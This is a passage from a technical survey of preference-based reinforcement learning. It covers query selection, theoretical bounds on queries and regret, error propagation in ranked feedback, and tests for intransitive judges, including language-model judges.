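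SURF, a method from 2022, creates labels from its reward model's predictions rather than from a list. When the model is confident about the outcome of a comparison nobody has judged, SURF trains on that prediction as a pseudo-label. This can make the model more consistent, but it adds no new information from the judge. If the model is confidently wrong about a rare action, pseudo-labels reinforce the mistake.

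SURF also crops the clips that the judge has compared and gives the shorter versions the same label. QPA does this too, and in Ni and colleagues' experiments it kept 35 to 45 of the 50 steps. The label may no longer fit after cropping, particularly if a rare action decided the comparison. If that action came in the last step, only one of the 11 possible 40-step crops contains it, and training on the other ten teaches the reward model to credit earlier steps instead.

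SENIOR and UBP2 returned to one label per answer. In other recent work, the judge considers more than two options at once. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) note in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that although longer rankings contain more information, earlier guarantees for such feedback did not improve as the number of options grew, and could get worse.

### How one wrong answer spreads

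One wrong answer can give many wrong labels in a ranked list, but only one when the judge compares independent pairs. Suppose a new clip is better than all 31 in the list, but the judge wrongly prefers the 16th clip to it. The search moves to the lower half, and the next four answers, all correct, can only move the new clip to the top of that half, just below the 16th clip. As a result, 16 of its 31 labels are wrong.

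Most mistakes cause fewer wrong labels, since a wrong answer later in the search moves the clip by fewer places. If the new clip is equally likely to belong in any place and the judge makes one mistake at a random point, 3.6 labels are wrong on average.

Ranking can reduce the overall share of wrong labels. If the existing list is correct and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 6% of the new labels are wrong. With a 30% error rate, about 20% are wrong. This may be why LiRE performed well with noisy answers. On a lever-pulling task, it did better with 30% of the answers flipped than independent pairs did with none flipped.

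However, the wrong labels all concern the same clip. If that clip is the only recording of a rare action, the errors consistently bias the reward model's estimate for that action. A simple safeguard is to ask the first question three times and take the majority answer. This requires two more answers and, if the errors are independent, cuts the risk of a wrong first step from 10% to 2.8%.

### Close comparisons

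SENIOR and UBP2 look for clear differences, whereas Drago and colleagues' query index favours close pairs.

Close comparisons become a problem when people answer them less reliably than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The model already allows for frequent mistakes on these comparisons, so unreliable answers alone don't make them useless.

Suppose two options differ in reward by 0.5, so the judge should pick the better one 62% of the time. If the judge sees no difference in half the cases and guesses, that falls to 56%, and each answer gives about a quarter as much information. A comparison across a gap of 2, which the judge always notices, is nearly twice as informative as the close comparison. Without the guessing, it would be less than half as informative as the close one.

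The evidence for close comparisons comes mainly from scripted judges. LiRE improved when its judge distinguished between more similar clips, which shows that correct answers to close comparisons are valuable, but not that people can give them.

Mu and colleagues found that people often struggle to label similar segments. Choi and colleagues combined LiRE with selection by disagreement, which helped on two tasks but hurt on a third. They suspect that it picked too many similar segments in that task, but a script made the comparisons, so human error can't explain the worse result.

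Hwang and colleagues had 35 people compare clips of a simulated running robot. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5 when they compared each new clip with the best so far, 3.0 when they compared it with the previous one and 2.2 when both clips were new. The first two methods both show only one new clip at a time, so that can't explain the difference between their ratings. Participants said it was convenient to compare with their favourite, which also tends to differ more from a random new clip than the previous clip does. Five of the participants trained the robot from scratch with 200 answers each, and comparing with the best led to 48% more reward than comparing two new clips. This is encouraging, but five people is a very small group.

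In the even smaller human test of LiRE, one of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task. When both methods used the modified formula, LiRE succeeded in 91% of attempts, compared with 43% for independent pairs.

Choosing the best gap requires knowing how often people err at each gap size, which none of these experiments measured. The conflict is milder if the rewards depend on shared features, because fairly large gaps are then the most informative. For a rare action with its own unknown reward, a moderate gap is a reasonable compromise, since each answer at a gap of 1 still carries 79% of the maximum information.

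## Algorithms with proven bounds on queries and regret

A proof can bound the number of answers a query rule needs on every task that meets its assumptions, while experiments measure the savings only on the tasks tested. Most proofs in this field guarantee only a good policy, which is a weaker result than Drago and colleagues' guarantee over all state-action pairs.

### A store of recovered rewards

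Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms need a number after every step. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, supply these numbers through a component that they call the Preference-to-Reward interface. The agent first runs a random policy and keeps one result as the reference. Whenever the learning algorithm then needs the reward of an item, which can be a state-action pair or a whole trajectory, the interface does one of three things:

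1. If it has already stored a value for the item, it returns that value.
2. If all reward functions that fit the stored values nearly agree on the difference between the item and the reference, it returns this difference without a query.
3. Otherwise, it has the judge compare the item with the reference m times, converts the share of wins into log-odds and stores the result. It then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

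If each of the health programme's 300 calls has its own reward, the third case can occur at most 299 times. Collecting 1,600 answers each time gives a standard error of about 0.05 and a total of at most 478,400 answers, whether the agent takes a million steps or a billion. If the rewards depend on ten features, roughly ten such batches are enough, because the values of ten suitable calls determine all the weights.

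The proof uses the eluder dimension, d, to extend this argument to other reward models. It is the length of the longest list of items in which each item's reward is still in doubt after the agent has learned the earlier ones. For a table of separate rewards, d is about the number of entries, and for a linear model about the number of features. The number of answers is at most of order

κ²d²/g²,

where g is the error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The constant κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all possible comparisons, so it is large when some comparisons have almost certain outcomes.

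For a table with S states, A actions and H steps per run, g is about ε/H if the final policy may lose ε. Wang and colleagues' bounds are then H²S²A²κ²/ε² answers and H³SA/ε² runs. The agent needs no more runs than it would with true rewards, but the number of answers can exceed the number of runs. With 20 states, two actions, five steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds allow about 200 answers per run. The proof keeps the combined error of all stored values small, which matters when the agent combines them through shared features. In a table, the agent uses each value by itself, so the bound on answers doesn't need a factor of SA, and removing it leaves about five answers per run.

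The interface has an unusual advantage for rarely visited pairs, because a pair gets its full batch of comparisons on the first visit. Wang and colleagues can therefore guarantee an accurate reward even for a pair that the agent reaches once. The guarantee assumes that the judge can look at the same recording 1,600 times and answer independently each time. The fixed reference can also be a poor choice. If a random policy produced it, good trajectories will beat it nearly every time, so their wins will provide little information about how good they are.

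### Asking only when the best action is in doubt

An agent can stop asking sooner if its only goal is to act well. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents AURORA, an algorithm for settings in which the agent's actions don't affect later states. AURORA keeps all the preference functions consistent with the answers so far. In each new state, it lists the actions that are best under at least one of these functions. If there is only one such action, the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise, the agent picks two of them and asks the judge to compare them.

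Suppose the programme can phone a mother, text her or visit her. Relative to a phone call, a text is worth −0.2 ± 0.1 and a visit is worth −0.5 ± 0.4. Phoning is best under every plausible reward, so the agent stops querying in this state and never learns whether a visit is slightly or much worse than a call.

How long this takes depends on the gap Δ between the best action and the next best. If two actions are nearly equal, telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 16/Δ² answers, which is 64 for a gap of 0.5 and 1,600 for a gap of 0.1. Sekhari and colleagues prove that over T rounds, ignoring the number of actions and logarithmic factors,

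regret ≤ min(√T, d/Δ) and queries ≤ min(T, d²/Δ²),

if every state has a gap of at least Δ. The agent doesn't need to know Δ in advance. For a fixed gap, the number of queries therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Near-ties weaken this result because, without a minimum gap, the query bound contains the square of the number of rounds in which the gap is small. In a million rounds, 1,000 near-ties make this term about a million, which is no better than asking every time. Some of this weakening is unavoidable, since Sekhari and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose regret never exceeds the order of √T must, on some tasks, ask in a constant fraction of rounds.

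The paper's second algorithm handles tasks with H steps by running one copy of AURORA for each step, which multiplies both bounds by H. An expert answers each query by comparing two actions based on what would follow if the expert took over afterwards. The agent can outperform the expert because it learns which action the expert would rank highest, even if the expert's own policy wouldn't take it.

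### Trading regret for queries

AURORA must track every plausible preference function, which is rarely practical. In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2024) replace this set with random draws. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In each round, their algorithm fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, adds random noise to encourage exploration and computes a policy. It runs this policy and the one from the previous round, which gives two trajectories to compare.

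The agent then draws many pairs of reward functions from its current distribution and computes the gap between each pair's predictions of the difference in reward between the trajectories. It asks the judge only if the average gap is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it asks when the standard deviation of the predicted difference is above about 0.18. The agent can estimate the average gap quickly, and running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

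A higher threshold requires fewer queries but leaves more errors uncorrected. Wu and Sun set the threshold to T^(−b), for b between 0 and 1/2, and get regret of order T^(1−b) with on the order of T^(2b) queries. The table shows both quantities for T = 1,000,000 rounds, leaving out all other factors.

| b | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
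| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Cutting regret by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many queries. A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff in general.

However, the omitted factors are very large. One term of the regret bound is at least d^(17/2) · H^(11/2) · κ^(3/2). With ten features and five steps, it exceeds the largest possible loss until about 400 trillion rounds have passed, if the unspecified constant is 1. The theorem establishes how regret and the number of queries scale with time, but it can't be used to set a budget.

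The choice of what to compare is more useful in practice. Christiano and colleagues compared clips from the same policy. As that policy becomes less random, its trajectories become alike, so comparing them provides little information. Comparing the new policy's trajectories with those of an older policy avoids this problem, and the older policy improves along with the new one, unlike a fixed reference.

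### Picking a batch by experimental design

With all three methods, the agent may have to wait for an answer before it can continue. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues let the agent collect many pairs of trajectories first and then choose which to show the judge. Judges can work through such a batch in parallel.

Write x for the difference in features between the two trajectories of a pair, and V for λI plus the sum of x xᵀ over all comparisons made so far. The determinant of V measures how much the answers narrow down the reward weights, since the volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to 1/√det V. From a batch of candidate pairs, the algorithm picks the number of times n_x to ask about each one so as to maximise

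ln det(V + Σ n_x x xᵀ), with Σ n_x equal to the size of the batch.

This is the D-optimality criterion that Kahle and colleagues used for single options. An exact solution is hard to find, so the algorithm adds one query at a time. A query about x multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, and the algorithm picks the query with the largest factor. It stops early if the determinant reaches the value it would have had after one query about every pair in the batch.

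Suppose there are two features, the drop in a mother's engagement and her distance from the clinic. V starts as 2I, with determinant 4. The batch has five pairs that differ by 1 in the drop, and one that differs by 2 in distance. Asking about all six would raise the determinant to (2 + 5) × (2 + 4) = 42.

| Query | Factor for a drop pair | Factor for the distance pair | Choice | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
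| 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 | distance | 12 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.67 | distance | 20 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.40 | drop | 30 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.40 | distance | 42 |

The agent reaches the target with four queries instead of six, and three of the four are about the only pair that differs in distance. The criterion therefore favours queries about differences that are rare in the batch. But sets of queries with equal determinants can differ in how well they estimate each weight. After the four queries, the entry of V for the drop is 3, compared with 7 if the agent had asked about all six pairs.

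The criterion also does not account for how predictable an answer is. If the weight of distance were 3, the two trajectories in the distance pair would differ in reward by 6, and the judge would pick the worse one about once in 400 comparisons. An answer about the distance pair would give about 4% as much information as an answer about a drop pair with evenly matched trajectories, but the algorithm would still query the distance pair first. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use V because it takes much less computation to update than a matrix that includes p(1 − p).

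The agent starts a new batch whenever the pairs it has collected would multiply the determinant by more than 1 + C. With ten features, C = 1 and suitably scaled trajectories, this happens at most 133 times in 10,000 rounds. Batching therefore reduces the number of interruptions, but the theorem does not guarantee fewer queries. Regret is at most of order √((1 + C)κd³T), which matches the bound for asking in every round up to a constant factor.

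The evidence that fewer queries suffice comes from a simulation in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compared a version of their algorithm that queries in every round, one that queries in batches, and one that also selects its queries by design. They ran each version ten times, with answers generated from the task's true reward. All three did about as well as an agent trained on that reward, and the version with selected queries reached the highest performance with far fewer answers. However, balancing a pole is an easy task, and the experiment had no human participants.

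### Old answers and smooth rewards

In best-policy identification, only the final policy matters, not the losses during learning. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for an agent that starts with N recorded comparisons and can then collect one more in each of K episodes. Its algorithm, PSPL, uses the recorded comparisons to form a distribution over rewards and transition probabilities, then collects new comparisons in the same way as DPS. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions.

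The final policy's expected loss is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), multiplied by a factor that depends on the recorded data. If that factor, the constants and the logarithms are all set to 1, then guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with 20 states (S), two actions (A) and five steps (H) would require about ten million comparisons (K).

The factor for recorded data looks too small. It shrinks exponentially with N and depends on the skill of whoever gave the answers, but not on which state-action pairs the recordings contain. With 1,000 recorded comparisons and an error rate of 10%, it would divide the bound by more than 10³⁹. Yet if the best action in some state never appears in the recordings, no number of recordings can show that it is best. The theorem would need a condition on coverage to rule out such cases.

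In the proof, Agnihotri and colleagues build a first policy by counting how often each action occurs in preferred and rejected trajectories. They put actions that never occur in an "undecided" group, along with actions that lost at least as often as they won. In a state with a clear winner, the first policy never takes an undecided action, so only the later episodes can show that an untried action is better.

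In simulations of a river crossing and a car on a hill, PSPL had lower regret than DPS and a second earlier method. The second method had no recorded data, which gave PSPL an advantage in that comparison. PSPL did better with more recorded data and with better-informed judges.

When states and actions are continuous, an agent may never see the same state-action pair twice. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly according to a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. Their algorithm, PROSTO, infers the reward of a new pair from similar ones, much as a linear model does through shared features. In each round, it receives one answer comparing two trajectories.

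For the Matérn kernels, a common family, average regret always falls towards zero, though sometimes extremely slowly. With a kernel of smoothness 2.5, halving the bound on average regret takes about 33 times as many rounds if two numbers describe a state-action pair, about 4,100 times as many if five do, and about a billion times as many if ten do. With a regret of √T, it would take only four times as many in each case. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could come closer to √T. PROSTO is still the first method for this setting with both falling average regret and a polynomial running time.

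### The price of lopsided comparisons

The constant κ appears in most of these bounds. As in the bound for REGIME, it equals 2 + e^R + e^(−R) under the Bradley-Terry model, where R is the reward range. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, R is 10 and κ is above 22,000. When the judge compares whole trajectories, R is the largest difference between their total rewards, so ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1 also give an R of 10. At this κ, an agent with regret of order √κ · √T needs about 22,000 times as many rounds to reach a given average regret as it would if κ were 1. With regret of order κ√T, as in several older bounds for linear rewards, that factor is squared. The bounds for PROSTO and DOPL also contain a multiple of κ.

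Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute this exponential scaling to comparisons with much worse options. Suppose a language model's original response to a prompt has reward 0, a new one has reward 7 and the best possible one has reward 8. Against the original, the judge prefers the new response with probability 0.9991 and the best one with probability 0.9997. Telling the new and best responses apart at two standard errors takes about 15,000 comparisons of each with the original, but only about 15 if the judge compares them directly.

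Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps replacing the policy that it compares against. It trains a policy to win as often as possible against the current opponent, makes the result the new opponent and repeats this about R times. If the opponent is far below the best policy, winning almost as often as the best policy still means a constant improvement in reward. Once the opponent is good enough, the policy's shortfall in reward is at most about 20R times its shortfall in win probability. The total number of comparisons is of order

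dR⁷/ε²,

with a logarithmic factor for the number of candidate reward functions. This was the first bound for such an algorithm to grow polynomially with R, though R⁷ is itself large. It exceeds e^R until R reaches about 21, and e^(2R) until about 6.6. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features. Under the Bradley-Terry model they usually aren't linear in the features that determine the reward, so d may have to be much larger.

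Chen and colleagues trained a language model with eight billion parameters, using a simplified version of the algorithm and a reward model as the judge. On new prompts from the training source, the trained model beat the original in 73.3% of comparisons. Another exploration method, XPO, reached 73.0%, and a method without deliberate exploration reached 72.4%. On a public benchmark with a different judge, the three methods scored 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1. The gains are modest, and the experiments don't test how the number of answers grows with R.

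Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtain a sharper result for an agent that chooses among fixed options and faces no changing states. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the two options x and x′ with the highest value of

f(x) + f(x′) + w(x, x′).

Here f is the estimated reward, and w is the width of the range of plausible values for the difference between the two rewards. The agent therefore prefers pairs that are good, or whose difference it doesn't know well. As it learns, both options come close to the best one. The judge then finds them nearly equal, and 1/(p(1 − p)) approaches 4, whatever the reward range. For a linear reward with d features, regret is at most of order

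d√T + κd³.

The first term matches the best possible rate, and κ remains only in the second, which grows with T only through logarithms. With ten features, κ = 22,000 and constants of 1, the second term is larger until about five trillion rounds. The new bound falls below the older bound of κd√T much earlier, after about 10,000 rounds.

In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than most of the algorithms it was compared with. One of the others came close, and the main term of its regret bound also avoids κ. For general reward functions, the best pair in each round can be too hard to compute.

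Very bad options remain just as hard to measure. GINOP avoids κ only because it stops comparing them. If an option's reward is 10 below the best, estimating the difference directly with a standard error of 0.2 still takes about 550,000 answers. Comparing neighbours in a chain of options whose rewards are one unit apart would reduce this to about 13,000, but building such a chain doesn't help an agent minimise regret.

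### Why low regret allows large errors

Regret counts an error only when it leads the agent to a worse action. An action that the agent avoids adds nothing, whether its estimated reward is slightly too low or far too low. In fact, low regret limits how well the agent can know such an action. If every visit loses Δ and total losses are at most G, the agent can visit it at most G/Δ times. With one comparison per visit, always against the best action, the standard error of the estimated difference is at least about

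√(Δ / (G·p(1 − p))).

Suppose a visit to a particular mother is worth 2 less than a phone call, and this reward has no features in common with others. After ten comparisons, the agent has lost 20 and the standard error is about 1, which is just enough to conclude that a phone call is better. The agent can then avoid the visit for a million rounds without losing anything more, although as far as it can tell, the difference could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 240 comparisons and lose 480 in reward.

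Several answers per visit, or answers about similar actions, would weaken this conflict. This is why the Preference-to-Reward interface can give stronger guarantees about the state-action pairs it visits. When the judge compares whole trajectories, errors on different steps can cancel out, as with the two hospital calls. Wu and Sun state that they can't guarantee an accurate reward for single state-action pairs, and their proof uses only differences between trajectories.

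The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. T and K are the numbers of rounds, and ε is the permitted loss of the final policy.

| Method | Setting | Main assumption | Queries | Regret or final loss | Rarely visited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Table of S states and A actions, H steps | Judge compares single pairs; known link from rewards to answers | κ²H²S²A²/ε² | Final loss ε | Reward accurate to about ε/H for every pair visited |
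| Sekhari and colleagues | Actions don't affect later states | Best action leads by at least Δ | min(T, d²/Δ²) | min(√T, d/Δ) | Known only well enough to rule them out |
| Wu and Sun | Several steps | Linear rewards and transitions | T^(2b) | T^(1−b) | No bound for single pairs |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Several steps, batches of queries | Linear rewards; a solver for known rewards | At most about T | √(κd³T) | No bound for single pairs; design favours rare differences |
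| Agnihotri and colleagues | Table, with recorded answers | Every state reachable | K new answers | Final loss √(S²AH³/K) | No bound; unrecorded actions start as undecided |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Continuous states and actions | Smooth rewards and transitions | K | κ times a power of K below 1 | Inferred from similar pairs, without a separate bound |
| Chen and colleagues | One response per prompt | Linear preference probabilities | dR⁷/ε² | Final loss ε | Average over prompts, so rare prompts count little |
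| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Fixed options, no changing states | Linear rewards, for the bound shown | T | d√T + κd³ | No bound for options the agent stops comparing |

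## When answers do not follow the assumed model

Inferred preferences depend on an assumed link between rewards and answers, usually the Bradley-Terry model, so they can be wrong when answers do not follow it. Comparing options directly does not require this assumption, because the share of answers favoring an option estimates the preference for it, whatever the reasons behind the answers.

### A cycle and a careless judge

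Suppose the judge prefers a call to mother A over a call to mother B with probability 0.6, and B over C with probability 0.6. Each comparison has log-odds of 0.405, so the inferred log-odds of A over C are 0.81, which is a probability of 0.69. But this judge actually prefers A to C with probability 0.4, so the estimate is 0.29 too high and reverses the judge's preference. More answers about A and B, or B and C, only bring the estimate closer to 0.69. Three direct comparisons of A with C have a typical error of about 0.29 too, so they estimate this preference about as accurately as any number of indirect comparisons.

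DOPL would use the inferred estimate, which is wrong, because it has the smaller error margin. With 10,000 answers on each indirect comparison, it would keep doing so until it had nearly 1,500 direct answers.

Maximum likelihood uses all the answers, but it can't represent a cycle either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that maximum likelihood finds the rewards whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The table applies this result to the cycle, assuming the answers match the judge's probabilities exactly.

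| Answers on A–B, B–C and A–C | Fitted probability of A over B (true value 0.60) | Fitted probability of A over C (true value 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 100, 100, 4 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100, 100, 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Multiplying all the counts in a row by ten does not change the fitted rewards. Four answers about a rare comparison hardly affect the fit, so the error remains in the comparisons with the fewest answers. The fitted rewards also shift when the agent's behavior changes the mix of comparisons, even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

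A careless judge causes a different error. Suppose the rewards exist and the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge's intended answers, but 10% of the answers are flipped at random. Three options have rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The judge intends to pick the better of two options with probability 0.88 when their rewards differ by 2. After the flips, the better option wins 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 80%, of the time, so the log-odds are 1.42 instead of 2. Adding the log-odds for the two steps gives 2.83, which implies that the best option would beat the worst 94% of the time, but it would win only 89% of direct comparisons.

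The inferred probability is too high as a forecast of answers, but the inferred reward difference of 2.83 is below the true difference of 4. A direct comparison would lower it further, to 2.05, while a chain of eight steps of 0.5 would raise it to 3.2. Random flips distort the scale of the rewards but never reverse the order of two options. They are also easy to correct with a known error rate, which can be estimated from comparisons with obvious answers. Subtracting 0.1 from the observed share and dividing by 0.8 recovers the intended 0.88.

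### Testing the model with a loop

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons sum to zero, because each option's reward enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the cycle, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are each 0.405, so they sum to 1.22. With flipped answers, the sum is 2.83 − 2.05 = 0.78.

The variances add around a cycle as they do along a path, so with about 34 answers per comparison, the cycle's sum is two standard errors from zero. For the flipped answers, reaching that distance takes about 150 per comparison, because their sum is smaller and their probabilities are further from one half.

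Counting cycles can miss departures from the assumed model. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.60, B to C with 0.60 and A to C with 0.55, the preferences contain no cycle, but the model predicts 0.69 for the last comparison from the first two. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split any set of preferences into a part explained by rewards and a cyclic part. The cyclic part can be present even when the preferences form a consistent order, as in this example.

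The smallest set of queries that connects 300 calls has 299 comparisons and no loops. Whatever the answers, some set of rewards then fits them perfectly (if no comparison is unanimous), even if the judge's preferences are cyclic. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their test can't detect any lack of fit in this case. Every further pair adds one independent loop, up to 44,551 when the judge has compared all pairs. A few redundant queries therefore make possible a check that repeating the original 299 comparisons can't provide. Drago and colleagues' algorithm SERE already collects the data for such a check, since the 36 comparisons at the start of its search contain 28 independent loops, but it loses all of these loops when it keeps only eight comparisons.

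Comparisons can be inconsistent around a longer loop even when every triangle is consistent. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with a loop of six options. This can happen only if some pairs are missing, as is normal for an agent with few queries. Singh and Davidov (2026) state that detection requires an inconsistent triangle among the observed comparisons. That seems too strict, because by their own formula a single loop of four options leaves one degree of freedom for the test.

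The check is weakest for rarely visited pairs, where the agent relies most on inference. Any loop through such a pair uses two of its comparisons. With four answers on each, the standard error of the sum is at least 1.4, so the sum has to exceed about 2.8 to be distinguishable from noise, which is more than twice its value in the cycle.

Pooling many loops helps detect a general misfit. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that with n options and k answers on every pair, the smallest detectable deviation from the model, measured as a root-mean-square average over all pairs, is of order 1/√(nk). For 300 options and one answer per pair, this is about 0.06 in preference probability if the constant is 1. The paper also shows that a deviation of order 1/√n, again about 0.06, can make the fitted ranking disagree with a ranking by average win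 rate. One answer per pair may therefore be barely enough to detect a misfit that already changes the ranking.

A model that passes the test may still be wrong about pairs that nobody has compared. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the test to other formulas linking rewards to answers and to sparser networks of comparisons. They test only the observed comparisons because the data can't show whether the model would fit the others. But inferred preferences concern those other comparisons, so collecting answers for a few of them is a useful check.

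### Cycles from noise and from disagreement

Some cycles in the answers occur by chance. If three options are equally good and the judge compares each pair once, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so cycles occur 25% of the time. The judge with the true cycle produces them 28% of the time. But under the Bradley-Terry model, cycles in the two directions are equally likely, whatever the rewards, while 77% of the cyclic judge's cycles go in one direction. With repeated answers about the same three options, the direction of the cycles can therefore reveal a real cycle when a simple count can't.

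Real cycles in pooled answers may come from people who each have a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the programme's staff rank the calls A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each person picks the option they rank higher with probability 0.8. Two of the three groups rank A over B, so A beats B with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, which reproduces the cycle from the beginning of this section.

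The pooled answers may not show who disagrees about what. If half the staff rank the calls A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that people would have to rank at least three options at a time to reveal the types of preference among them. Recording who gave each answer also helps, since the programme can then fit separate rewards for each person. However, each person has to give enough answers to connect all the options, which is hard when some options are rare.

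### How often judges are intransitive

When language models compared long-form answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The test excludes triples in which two of a model's choices already rule out a cycle, so choosing at random would produce cycles in 50% of the triples tested, compared with 25% of all triples. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better.

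How a model gives its judgment also affects how often its preferences are intransitive. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) had GPT-4o compare chatbot responses on a five-point scale and took the mean of the model's probabilities over the five points. Only 2.0% of triples were intransitive. When models reasoned in writing before ranking a pair, they were more accurate but also more intransitive, so a low rate of intransitivity does not by itself show that a judge is more accurate.

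A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so researchers can measure its preferences without sampling many answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses these probabilities to count intransitive triples. A loop test that used them would need far fewer queries than a test on a human judge, whose probabilities researchers have to estimate from repeated answers.

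Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) made the most careful attempt to rule out noise, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They used four wordings of each question, showed the options in both orders and repeated every query.

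Their test checks for strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then the rate at which A beats C must be at least the larger of those two rates. Any judge with one fixed reward per option and the same kind of random error on each satisfies this condition, and so does the careless judge whose answers are flipped. Nearly all combinations of model and task violated it by more than sampling noise could explain. Violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

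Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent orderings, as the three groups of staff do. Their fitted mixtures often predicted new answers better than a single ordering did. For the runaway car, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the method became unreliable at five orderings in tests on artificial data. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because the fit produced only one ordering in eight of the 28 combinations. Differing values can't be the whole explanation either, because the effective number for OLMo 3 7B was 4.9 on city populations, which have one correct order.

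People's answers to the runaway-car question gave an effective number of 2.6 orderings. Because the answers came from many people, they show disagreement within the group, not necessarily cycles in any one person's preferences. Singh and Davidov's 2024 paper lists several experiments since 1969 that found intransitive choices, and others that cast doubt on how common such choices are. The evidence for persistent cycles is therefore better for language models than for individual people.

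In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small language models compare households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. If rewards are evenly spaced and the gap stays fixed as options are added, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the share of cyclic triples falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of options. The measured share stayed constant, which Pokharel and colleagues present as a departure from the model. But they varied the number of options by drawing random subsets of the same cases, which leaves the expected share unchanged for any judge, including one who follows the model exactly.

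Llama had the fewest cycles on all four data sets, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the procedure. A judge that picked a new random order for each run would never produce a cycle within a run, but its rankings would be worthless. The test for cycles therefore has to be combined with a check that the judge gives similar answers on another occasion.

### Tolerating a limited deviation

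An agent can also keep using a slightly wrong model and limit how much its errors hurt performance. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers M sources of answers, such as people or reward models. In each of K episodes, every source compares the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the agent's trajectory may differ from an ideal judge's, but for each source these differences add up to at most ω over all K episodes. The differences needn't be random, and they can depend on what the agent has done before.

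If the transition probabilities are known, the regret is at most of order

√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out the number of features and logarithmic factors. Regret here is the lost probability of beating the reference policy. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of the larger of the two terms.

A loss of order ω is unavoidable. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½, but every source answers both comparisons at random. Each source stays within its budget, yet the answers contain no information about which action is better, so the agent picks the worse one about half the time and loses about ω/2 in total. Adding more sources doesn't help, because none of their answers reflect the difference between the actions.

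An algorithm that treats the answers as if they came from the ideal judge can do much worse. In some cases its regret is of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. The table compares the two for 10,000 episodes and four sources, with constants set to 1.

| Average deviation per episode | ω | Regret bound with the new algorithm | Worst-case regret if the agent ignores the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 60 | 1,000 |
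| 0.01 | 100 | 150 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 10,000 |

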